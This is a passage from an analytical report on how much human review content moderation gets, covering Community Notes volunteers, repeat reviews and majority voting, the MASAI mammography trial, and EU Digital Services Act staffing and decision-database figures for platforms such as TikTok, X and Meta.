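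By June 2026, 1.41 million people had written or rated at least one note on X, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. About 605,000 were active in a given month, and about 40,000 of them wrote a note. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors had written 36% of the published notes. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, a tenth of the raters gave 61.5% of the ratings.

The public never sees much of this work. Of the notes that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed, 9.4% counted as helpful and 87.1% still needed more ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos's data contain about 213 million ratings and 253,000 published notes, or roughly 840 ratings per published note. Assuming 30 seconds per rating, that is seven hours per published note, not counting the time to write it. Much of that time goes to unpublished notes, including bad ones that raters were right to stop.

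Community Notes are also slow. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites two estimates of the average delay before X publishes a note, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. With either delay, the note comes too late for most readers of a post that spreads widely on its first day.

Volunteers also choose what to work on. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found that when a claim is hard to check, raters more often complain that the note on it misses key points, but found no such pattern for complaints about errors or poor sources. Notes on difficult claims are therefore less likely to be published, though readers may need help most with these claims. Like the paid moderators in India who skipped slow items, volunteers can appear active while difficult work remains undone.

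The number of notes on X has become a worse measure of human effort since the platform began to accept notes written by AI. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of AI writers now produce most of the helpful notes. People still rate the notes, so the ratings are a better measure of human review.

### Too few raters in small languages

To be published, a note in a language with few users on X needs support from readers of that language on both sides of a disagreement. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 671,358 notes on X from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. Five languages accounted for over 90% of them. Notes in English had 104,852 authors, compared with 896 for Arabic. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note rated helpful, even though X uses modified versions of its model to make publication easier where there are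 few participants.

Greek notes on X show the shortage of raters more directly. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a typical Greek note received 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall. Only 7.8% of Greek notes were published, compared with 10.9% overall, but the Greek rate rose to 11.7% after adjusting for the number of ratings, which suggests that Greek notes fail mostly for lack of raters. The adjustment may make the system look better than it is, though, because published notes attract further ratings, so a high count is partly a result of publication.

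Small languages can have a high share of helpful notes. Serbian had only 1,818 notes in Stewart and colleagues' data, but 24% of them were helpful, the highest share of any language with more than 1,000 notes. Hindi's share stayed below the overall rate even after Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for ratings. The number of speakers clearly doesn't fully explain these differences, and a platform that wants to know whether notes will work in a country should look at the ratings per note in that country's languages.

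In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) examines the US figures Meta offered as evidence of success, which were more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, or one note for every 28 contributors. Mündges takes the 50,000 to be published notes. If so, the ratio has improved since September 2025, when *meta expands community notes with user alerts* (Dataconomy, 2025) reported 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, 6% of them published, or one published note for every 78 contributors.

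Meta also said that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The number of contributors is even less informative than a headcount of employees, since it doesn't show how many were active last month, and on X fewer than half were.

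### Should volunteer hours count towards a platform's capacity?

Leaving volunteers out of a measure of oversight can make a service look almost unsupervised when people check it all day. It also hides work that a company would otherwise have to pay for, so Li and colleagues want volunteers to be able to use estimates of that work when they bargain with Reddit. A volunteer who has spent years in a community for a small town or a rare disease can also recognise a local slur or a dangerous remedy that a contractor with 19 seconds per item would miss. For this reason, Li and colleagues doubt that Reddit could replace its volunteers altogether.

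However, volunteers spend some of their time on work that no platform would pay its safety staff to do. About 11% of the human actions in the Reddit logs (calculated from the daily counts) changed the topic labels on posts. Volunteers also enforce their own community's rules, and the time they spend removing off-topic jokes, for example, is not spent looking for threats.

The company also can't schedule volunteers to cover Christmas night or a language that none of them speaks, and it can't stop them from leaving. On X, 40% of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with only 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. During a short outage in May 2025, when notes weren't visible, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level.

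Volunteers can also leave together. In 2015 Reddit's moderators closed thousands of subreddits to the public in protest at poor tools and support. They did so again in June 2023 over Reddit's plan to charge for data access that many outside apps and moderation tools relied on. Paid moderation can end suddenly too, as it did when Meta ended its contract with Sama, but in that case the company made the decision, not the moderators.

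When moderators close a subreddit in protest, they work fewer hours, but they also have less to review because the subreddit takes in few or no new posts. Users are in more danger if the moderators give up and the community stays open.

A measure of how much human review a community gets should include volunteer hours, with an estimate of those that weren't logged. Volunteer hours should be left out when assessing whether the company provides enough oversight, because the company can't promise that volunteers will keep working. A platform that relies on volunteers should report their hours separately and keep paid reviewers in reserve. Replacing the 20 core volunteers in the table would take 15 full-time employees, who would first have to learn the rules of unfamiliar communities.

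## When several people review the same item

Reviewer-hours, paid or unpaid, produce reviews, but several of those reviews may be of the same post. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- *Reviews performed* counts every time a person looks at an item and reaches a decision.
- *Unique items reviewed* counts each item once, however many people looked at it.
- *Reviewers per item*, written k, is the number of people who review the same item.

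Suppose a team performs 9,000 reviews in a day. It covers 9,000 items if one person reviews each item, but only 3,000 if three people do. At 50 reviews an hour, the work takes 180 reviewer-hours either way, so the two cases can't be told apart from the payroll or the number of reviews.

Companies may also publish the number of cases they closed. TSPA notes that this number can include cases that needed no review, for instance because the user had already deleted the post. The numbers of reports and reviews differed widely in a case taken up by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to hear appeals against its decisions. In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Eleven users reported the post, one of them twice. Meta's systems sent two of the 12 reports to human reviewers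 and closed the other ten without human review.

### Why people review an item again

In *independent parallel review*, several people judge the same item without seeing each other's decisions. If they disagree, the majority decides or another reviewer settles it. This makes the decision more reliable, because one person's mistake no longer determines it. It is also expensive. Tonneau and colleagues write that a single reviewer or an algorithm makes many of the decisions at large platforms.

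*Quality control*, the rechecking of a sample of decisions, shows how often reviewers are wrong but corrects few mistakes directly, because most decisions are never rechecked. A random sample of 300 decisions can measure an error rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Platforms also have to check their software, and *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating moderation queues, describes sending a sample of the posts it flags to the ordinary human queues. Each of these checks takes time that a reviewer could have spent on a new item.

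In an *escalation*, a specialist's decision replaces the first reviewer's, so any gain comes from the specialist's expertise. An *appeal* can correct a wrong decision, but only if somebody complains. TSPA warns that a low overturn rate may mean that most of the original decisions were correct, or that users have given up appealing.

*Accidental duplication* happens when ten reports of one post become ten separate jobs, or when copies of one video enter the queue separately. Nobody compares the answers, so the extra reviews mostly waste reviewers' time. They can also make wrongful removals more likely. Suppose each reviewer independently removes 5% of harmless posts by mistake, and one decision to remove is enough to take a post down. Ten reviews of a harmless post would then remove it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which people could exploit by organising false reports.

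Platforms therefore try to merge duplicates. Meta's specialists reviewed a video of the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall and decided to remove it. Meta added the video to a bank of known material, and its software then automatically removed two matching posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*.

Merging goes too far when it treats reports of different violations as duplicates, as happened with the Polish post. Both reports that reached reviewers were about suicide and self-injury, and both times the post stayed up. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024) says that a moderator reviewed one of the three appeals that followed and again left the post up. The other two were about hate speech, and Meta sent neither to a person because it merges multiple reports on the same content. Only after the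 Board had selected the case did Meta decide that the post broke both sets of rules. Moderators had reviewed it three times, but never in response to a complaint about hate speech.

### What a majority vote adds

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. The simplest version assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

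If each reviewer is right with probability p, three of them reach the right majority decision with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. The same calculation gives 94.2% for five reviewers.

Over 1,000 items, one reviewer per item makes 200 mistakes, three make 104, and five make 58. Going from one reviewer to three takes 2,000 more reviews and prevents 96 mistakes, or about 21 extra reviews per mistake prevented. Going from three to five takes another 2,000 reviews but prevents only 46 more mistakes, or about 43 extra reviews per mistake prevented.

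The platform can get the same 89.6% with fewer reviews. If the first two reviewers agree, a third can't change the majority, so the platform needs a third only when they disagree. At 80% accuracy that happens with 32% of items, which brings the average down from 3 reviews per item to 2.32. The 9,000 reviews would then cover about 3,880 items instead of 3,000. English breast screening has a similar arrangement. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes 46 centres where two experts assessed every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). When the two disagreed, 13 centres brought in a third reader and 33 left the decision to a group.

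Majority voting makes decisions less accurate when most reviewers are wrong. A post containing a new coded slur needs one reviewer who knows the slur, because if only 40% of moderators recognise it, a majority of a three-person panel will recognise it 35% of the time and a majority of a five-person panel 32%.

The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter *Jury Theorems* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same title) calls this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Moderators can often use an expert's reading of the written rules as the right answer, but even experts would disagree about some borderline posts. A panel can still make decisions on those posts more consistent, so that the outcome depends less on who is on shift.

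*Venire* (2024) presents a system that predicts where moderators will disagree and sends those cases to a panel. In one simulation, about 60% of comments had to go to a panel to nearly match the consistency of sending all of them. With three people on each panel and one reviewer for each remaining comment, that averages 2.2 reviews per comment. The simpler rule of adding a third reviewer when the first two disagree needed 2.32 in the example above, so predicting disagreement may not save many reviews.

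### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers at one company usually have the same training and guidelines, so a misleading guideline misleads all of them. Suppose each reviewer is right about 80% of items, but misleading guidelines make everyone wrong about the same 10%. Even if their other mistakes are independent, the majority can't be right about more than 90% of items, however many reviewers the platform adds.

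Seeing the first verdict has a similar effect, because a hurried second reviewer may simply accept it. The table compares both problems with the ideal case. (The 10% and the half are invented.)

| Share of decisions that are right | One reviewer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer's mistakes are independent | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| A guideline misleads everyone on 10% of items | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
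| Later reviewers copy the first verdict on half of items | 80% | 84.8% | 87.1% |

Data from Pinterest suggest that reviewers often make the same mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, compared one trained reviewer with a majority of three, treating experts' decisions as correct. The majority caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.8 points more in another. False alarms fell by 1.9 and 1.3 points, respectively.

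Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, but in the paper's second policy area, one AI model caught 8.2 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer, so the human can't have caught more than 91.8%. Three reviewers at that level who made independent mistakes would catch 98.1% by majority vote, a gain of 6.3 points, which is more than twice the gain that Dobi and colleagues measured. Independent mistakes would produce the measured gain only if a single reviewer caught about 56% of violations, which seems low for trained staff. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the reviewers seem to have often missed the same items.

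Fatigue could have the same effect. *Fatigue in radiology* cites a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. They made major errors in 2% of their reports in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In the English screening programme, both experts read each batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms in the same order, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, so two readers who tire towards the end of a batch might miss the same cancers.

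To try to reduce the mistakes readers share, the CO-OPS trial had one expert read the batch backwards. This didn't work, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, so tiredness may explain few of those mistakes. But at most centres the second expert could see the first one's decision, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Hiding the first verdict costs a moderation team almost nothing, and it should come before hiring a third reviewer.

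### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Cutting repeat reviews doesn't always lead to more missed cases. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

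The radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. That is 1.15 readings per woman examined, compared with 2.07. Both averages appear to include meetings at which two radiologists looked again at a difficult case. Radiologists detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

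When screening detects more cancers, some of the extra ones might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

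A difference that small could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and was equally good at clearing women without cancer.

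MASAI tested a whole procedure, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if a programme just dropped its second reader. Hernström and colleagues explain that radiologists in the AI group could see the risk scores and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks around suspicious spots after their own reading. The radiologists still made their own decisions, and called back only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk class. A lone radiologist without this help might well find fewer cancers than two. The trial also used one AI product in one part of Sweden, and most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

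*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a more direct test, the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Cancer detection was at least as good, at 1.04 times the rate with two radiologists. These results may not apply to content moderation. Researchers could count missed cancers because they often cause symptoms later, but a threatening message that a moderator misses may never come to anyone's attention.

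### Which repeat reviews to cut

Skipping a repeat review is reasonable if the review would almost never change the decision. The clearest example is a third opinion after two reviewers have agreed. Another is a review of the fifth report that makes the same complaint about the same post.

Exact copies of a video also rarely need separate reviews, as long as the context is the same. Context matters because a news programme may show an attack to inform people, while a fan page may use the same clip to celebrate it. A decision about a banked video applies to every copy, so it deserves more care than an ordinary decision. Three independent reviews before banking would still replace 2,000 separate reviews for a video with 2,000 copies.

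Cutting a repeat review removes a safeguard if nothing else would reveal the first reviewer's mistakes. Moving quality-control checkers back to ordinary review shortens the queue, but the company then no longer knows how often its reviewers are wrong. Mistakes can also go unnoticed when software chooses which items get a second reviewer, because the items it wrongly classifies as safe get only one. A platform can guard against this by having a second person recheck a random 2% of the single-review items without seeing the first decision, which adds about 2% to the time spent reviewing those items.

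A second review is also worth keeping for decisions that nobody can undo, such as letting an AI agent delete the only copy of a customer's records, because an appeal would come too late.

### How to report repeated reviews

A company that publishes the number of reviews should also publish the number of unique items and the reason for each repeat. Here is how it could break down the 9,000 reviews from the start of the section. (All the numbers are invented.)

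| Reviews performed | Number |
|---|---|
| First review of an item | 6,000 |
| Independent second review | 1,200 |
| Third review after a disagreement | 240 |
| Quality control | 300 |
| Escalation | 160 |
| Appeal | 600 |
| Accidental duplicates | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 |

The team reviewed 6,000 unique items an average of 1.5 times each. Only 20% of the items had an independent second review, although readers could infer from the average that half did. The 500 accidental duplicates made up 5.6% of the reviews, and better merging could free most of the time spent on them.

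The two independent reviewers disagreed about 240 of 1,200 items, a disagreement rate of 20%. A company should state how it calculates this rate, because TSPA describes two ways to measure consistency. One is the share of items on which any reviewers disagreed, and the other is the share of reviews that went against the majority. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the first measure gives 48% and the second gives 16%.

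A low disagreement rate can mean that reviewers are accurate, or that they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, a 20% disagreement rate means that each is right about 89% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than that. If a company's disagreement rate falls, it should therefore have experts recheck some of the items on which the reviewers agreed.

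## What transparency reports say about moderation staff

European law requires the largest platforms to publish the size of their moderation workforce, though not a breakdown of repeated reviews like this one. Under Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people it dedicates to moderating the service it offers there and which of the EU's official languages they know. It must also describe their qualifications, training and support.

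Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, wrote that the DSA has no specific rules about the resources a platform must devote to moderation. Platforms have to enforce their own rules diligently, but employing few moderators doesn't by itself break the law. Staffing figures are therefore mostly useful for comparing platforms or following one platform over time, and both uses require consistent counting.

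The first reports came out in November 2023. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) compared the staffing and language skills of six platforms and cautioned that such a count gives only partial information. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that file formats, labels and categories differed between services. The Commission therefore wrote a common template, which is part of its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The largest platforms first used the template to report on July to December 2025 and had until the end of February 2026 to publish those reports.

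### What platforms have to count

The regulation's instructions define three staffing figures:

- *Internal moderators* are people whom the provider of the service employs directly.
- *External moderators* are contracted staff whose employer is outside the provider's legal group.
- *Moderators with sufficient linguistic expertise* are all those, internal or external, who know a given official language at level B2 or better. B2 is the fourth of six levels on the scale that European language schools and examiners use.

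Platforms report their totals in FTE, and each FTE equals about 1,460 reviewer-hours a year under the earlier assumptions. Each platform must also explain in a separate text field how it calculated its staffing figures.

That explanation matters because the definitions leave much unspecified. A moderator who works for the provider's sister company fits neither of the first two definitions, since the provider doesn't employ her directly and her employer belongs to the same group. The regulation doesn't say how many hours make a full-time week, so someone on a 45-hour week and someone on a 36-hour week both count as one FTE, although the first works 25% longer.

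The biggest gap in the instructions is that they have no rule for counting moderators who handle posts from both inside and outside the EU. Suppose 1,000 Spanish-speaking moderators handle posts from Madrid and Mexico City, and a fifth of those posts come from the EU. The platform could report 1,000, because all of them are available for EU posts, or 200, because EU posts take up a fifth of their time. Two platforms with identical workforces could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of five.

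### Why the language rows don't add up to the total

A moderator who knows three languages appears in three language rows but only once in the total. Here is an invented team of 100 full-time moderators:

| Languages the moderators know | Moderators | German row | French row | English row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| German and English | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| French and English | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
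| German, French and English | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reported figure | 100 | 80 | 30 | 60 |

The three rows add up to 170, which overestimates the 100-person team by 70%. Adding just two rows also overcounts. The French and English rows add up to 90, but only 60 people know at least one of the two languages. Dividing the sum of all three rows by the team size does give the average number of languages per moderator, which is 1.7 here.

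Even the number in a single row is only an upper limit on how many people review posts in that language. All sixty people who know English also know German or French, so if the German and French queues are long, there may be nobody reviewing English posts.

Meta's report has an extreme version of this problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited the first harmonised reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% work exclusively in English. Its English row therefore repeats the total number of moderators, and anywhere from 4% to all of them could be reviewing English posts. Facebook and Instagram also share moderators, so adding the two platforms' figures would count everyone twice.

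In X's report, the number of moderators proficient in English is slightly higher than the total for all languages. Trujillo and colleagues treat this as an error, and it may well be one, but it could also come from mixing units. The instructions specify full-time equivalents for the total but only a "number of moderators" for each language, so two half-time English speakers could count as one in the total and two in the English row.

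YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as language-agnostic, without explaining what they do. Perhaps they review pictures and videos in which the words don't matter. But someone trying to find out whether YouTube can handle a threat in Slovak can't tell whether to count any of them.

In its file, TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven of the 24 official languages. For Irish, for example, it used "ie" instead of "ga". A program that looks for "ga" will find no row for Irish and may report that TikTok has no moderators for it. Trujillo and colleagues worked out the intended languages from the other rows and the accompanying text. Such mistakes are easy to fix, but they show that a person still needs to read the file, even when it is in a standard format.

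### What the template leaves out

The template has no field for the hours when moderators are on duty. A platform with 100 full-time-equivalent moderators might have someone working around the clock or nobody working between Friday evening and Monday morning. Platforms also don't have to publish how long a moderator has for each item.

The reports also leave out staff turnover. They don't count volunteers, because the platform neither employs nor contracts them, so X's staffing figure excludes everyone who rates Community Notes.

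The template requires platforms to report the number of notices and the number of items they refer to separately, so if two users report the same video, that counts as two notices about one item. But platforms don't have to report how many people reviewed the video, so the number of reviewers per item is unknown.

Perhaps the most serious omission is the number of items that people reviewed and left up. Platforms report how many restrictions they imposed without automation, but a moderator who approves a harmless post has also done a review. TikTok's figures show how much work could be missing. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators. People were therefore involved in about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 1,640 per moderator, which is 14 per working day, assuming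 235 working days a year.

The moderators in the Indian study received about 1,500 items a shift. If TikTok's moderators had a similar load, 99% of their reviews would have ended without a removal. They may instead have a much lighter load, or spend most of their time on appeals, rechecks and other work. The published totals are consistent with all of these possibilities, which would mean very different amounts of spare capacity.

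### Why TikTok's figure fell

TikTok has the longest run of published figures for the EU. The table lists each figure with the period it covers, because press reports often date the figures by when they were published.

| Period covered | Published | Moderators | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | April 2024 | 6,287 | |
| January–June 2024 | October 2024 | 6,354 | +1% |
| July–December 2024 | Early 2025 | 5,807 | −9% |
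| January–June 2025 | August 2025 | About 4,650 (estimate) | −20% |
| July–December 2025, first use of the template | February 2026 | 3,674 | −21% |
| January–June 2026 | August 2026 | 3,738 | +2% |

The first two figures come from Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, and the third from Social Media Today and The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). For the first half of 2025, Social Media Today reports only that the number had fallen 26% since September 2023. The estimate applies that percentage to the late-2023 figure of 6,287. This assumes the number hardly changed between September and late 2023. The 3,674 is the latest figure minus the 64 moderators TikTok added in 2026.

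TikTok's figure fell by 41% from its peak in early 2024 to the first half of 2026. TikTok may have fewer people, but some of the drop could be because it switched from counting people to counting full-time equivalents, or changed which people it includes.

The fall up to mid-2025 most likely reflects a cut in the number of moderators. About 1,700 of the 2,616 moderators lost from the count had gone before July 2025, when the template became compulsory. TikTok may have switched to counting full-time equivalents before then, because the Commission had encouraged platforms to adopt the template early, but part-time work would have to be very common to explain a fall of 27%. TikTok was also cutting moderation jobs in this period. The London redundancies came slightly later, in August 2025, and could affect the EU figure because it counts moderators by the content they review, wherever they work.

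The next fall, from about 4,650 to 3,674, is harder to interpret because it coincides with the new template. For the change of unit to explain the whole fall, the average moderator would have to work 79% of full time, or about 32 hours in a 40-hour week, which would be unusual for outsourced moderation. A change of scope could have a larger effect. If TikTok had previously counted everyone who reviewed any European content and now counted only the European part of their time, the figure could fall by a fifth without anyone leaving. The methodology note should record a change like that, so anyone comparing figures from before and after July 2025 should check it first. Social Media Today compares the 2024 and 2026 totals without mentioning the unit.

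The last two figures use the same template, which makes them the safest to compare. They suggest that the decline stopped in early 2026.

The total number of moderators can also rise while the number for some languages falls. In the first half of 2024, TikTok's total rose by 67, but Kroet reports that the number of English, French and German moderators fell. The growth was in moderators without a specific language, and TikTok still had nobody dedicated to Maltese. Under the template, a moderator on the English queue who knows Maltese at B2 level would count in the Maltese row, so that row could go from zero to one without anyone reviewing a post in Maltese.

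### How many moderators each language gets

The language rows are more informative next to the amount of content in each language. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study from 2025, Tonneau and other researchers made this comparison for several platforms. They calculated the number of moderators per unit of content in a language and divided it by the same figure for English:

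relative staffing = (moderators for the language ÷ posts in the language) ÷ (moderators for English ÷ posts in English)

A value of 100% means that the language gets as many moderators per post as English.

According to an online summary, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used staffing figures from DSA reports between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, averaged over the reporting periods. If a platform reported no moderators for an official EU language, the researchers counted zero. They measured the amount of content using 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its results using posts that native speakers had labelled.

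X's staffing was the most uneven across languages. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that Spanish and Arabic each had 7% as many moderators per post as English, and Portuguese had 9%. English had 27 moderators per million daily posts, so Spanish and Arabic would each have had about two. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, despite having 78 times as many posts.

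On YouTube, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English level, while most of the other European languages were above it.

About 16 million X users in the EU, 14% of its users there, lived in countries where X had no moderator for the national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users. But the national language accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in those countries, so counting users overstates how much content lacked a moderator who could read it.

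A weakness of the comparison with English is that the posts and the moderator counts may cover different places. The tweets and videos came from all over the world, but DSA reports concern people who moderate the service in the EU. A platform might have a separate Spanish team for Latin America that doesn't appear in its European report. Spanish would then look badly understaffed because the calculation would include Latin American posts but not the team that moderates them. Languages spoken mostly inside Europe wouldn't have this problem. YouTube's results fit that pattern, with high values for most European languages and low ones for English, Spanish and Portuguese.

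The gap for YouTube could easily be an artefact, because fewer than one unreported moderator for each reported one would bring the three languages up to the English level. For X, it would take about 13 unreported Spanish moderators for each reported one. English posts also come mostly from outside the EU, so to close the gap, the missing Spanish teams would have to be much larger, relative to the reported ones, than any missing English teams. That seems unlikely, so X probably gave Spanish far less attention than English, even if 7% is too low.

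Multilingual moderators could also distort the comparison. If most moderators appear in the English row whatever they work on, as at Meta, the English level is too high and every other language looks worse than it is. Values are also unstable for languages with few moderators. According to The Media Leader, X had a single moderator for Bulgarian, so hiring a second would have doubled that language's value.

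Equal staffing per post isn't necessarily the right goal, because one language may have more harmful posts than another, or better software. The researchers also caution that the figure of 27 moderators per million English posts is of little use for judging whether English has enough. Tonneau and colleagues studied that question in their Twitter simulation, using the staffing counts from X's report for August to October 2023.

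### What the database of decisions adds

The DSA also created a public database of individual moderation decisions. When a platform removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account, it has to submit a statement of reasons. The statement records the rule that the post or account broke, the dates, and whether software found the violation and made the decision, but it doesn't include the post itself. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

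In principle, the database could show how much of a platform's enforcement involves people and how that share varies by type of harm and from day to day, which an annual or half-yearly staffing total can't show. But the database can't show how many people took part in a decision, and it omits reviews that left a post up. Platforms may state the language of the content but don't have to. According to AlgoSoc, none of the eight did in the first months, so researchers couldn't match decisions to the language rows of the staffing reports.

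The database is also much less complete for some platforms than for others. The next table compares the number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, according to the database and to the platform's own report. (The numbers are from Trujillo and colleagues, in millions, for the second half of 2025. YouTube's exclude ads.)

| Platform | Database | Platform's report |
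|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The two columns should roughly match, and they do for Meta's platforms and Pinterest. But YouTube reported almost 180 times as many actions as it submitted to the database. X has submitted only decisions about illegal content since the database opened, so its enforcement of its own terms is missing.

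A gap of this size can make a comparison between platforms misleading. An early study, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), found that TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. In the database for late 2025, the ratio was still about 280, which would suggest that X hardly moderated at all. But dividing the actions in the companies' own reports by their users gives a ratio of only about 4.5. (The ratios of 280 and 4.5 are calculated from the figures in the audit.)

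The information about automation is no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest also reported very high levels of full automation, but marked nearly all its statements as partly automated decisions about violations that people had found. X marked practically all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because the decisions came on the same day as the posts.

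Nobody outside the companies can tell which source is more accurate. Trujillo and colleagues note that the gaps could come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the rules. "Partly automated" could describe a moderator who studies a flagged post for two minutes, or one who approves software's suggestions in bulk.

TikTok's automation figures are similar in the two sources, with 91% of its decisions in the database and 93.8% of violating content in its report handled without people. But the sources cover different kinds of action and lead to different estimates of moderators' workload. The remaining 9% of decisions in the database is about 15 million, or 35 per moderator per working day. The same calculation from TikTok's published removals gives 16.

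The database is incomplete, and statements often reach it late. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and half of its statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days. Someone checking how a platform coped with a surge would have to wait for the late statements to arrive and then sort them by decision date.

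### Whether automation explains the smaller workforce

TikTok says it has fewer moderators because software does more of the moderation. TikTok (2024) wrote that automation made a large majority of its decisions, while people were important for complicated rules such as those on harmful misinformation. If software removes the obvious violations, the company needs fewer people to review them, and fewer moderators have to watch disturbing videos.

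Social Media Today reported that between 2023 and mid-2025, the share of violations detected by software rose from 49% to 90% for mental and behavioural health and from 38% to 77% for youth safety. Total removals also increased. For the second half of 2025, it reported TikTok's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were confirmed as correct.

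The 93.8% can only include violations that TikTok found, so it doesn't show how much of all harmful content the software catches. Suppose there are 1,000 violating posts. Software removes 469, moderators remove 31, and nobody notices the other 500. Automation has then handled 93.8% of the violations found but only 46.9% of all violations.

Cutting moderators would make this figure look better. If TikTok halved the team in the example and the remaining moderators found only 15 posts, the automated share would rise to 96.9% with the same software. A high or rising share therefore can't show that the company needed fewer moderators, since the share would also rise if the company had cut too many.

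In its official report, TikTok may have given the same number for a different measure, the *recall* of its software. Recall normally means the share of all violations that the software catches. Platforms have to report it along with *precision*, the share of the software's decisions that are right. The table compiled by Trujillo and colleagues lists TikTok's recall as 93.8% and its precision as 97.6%. The match between the recall figure and the earlier number suggests that TikTok's recall leaves out violations that nobody found.

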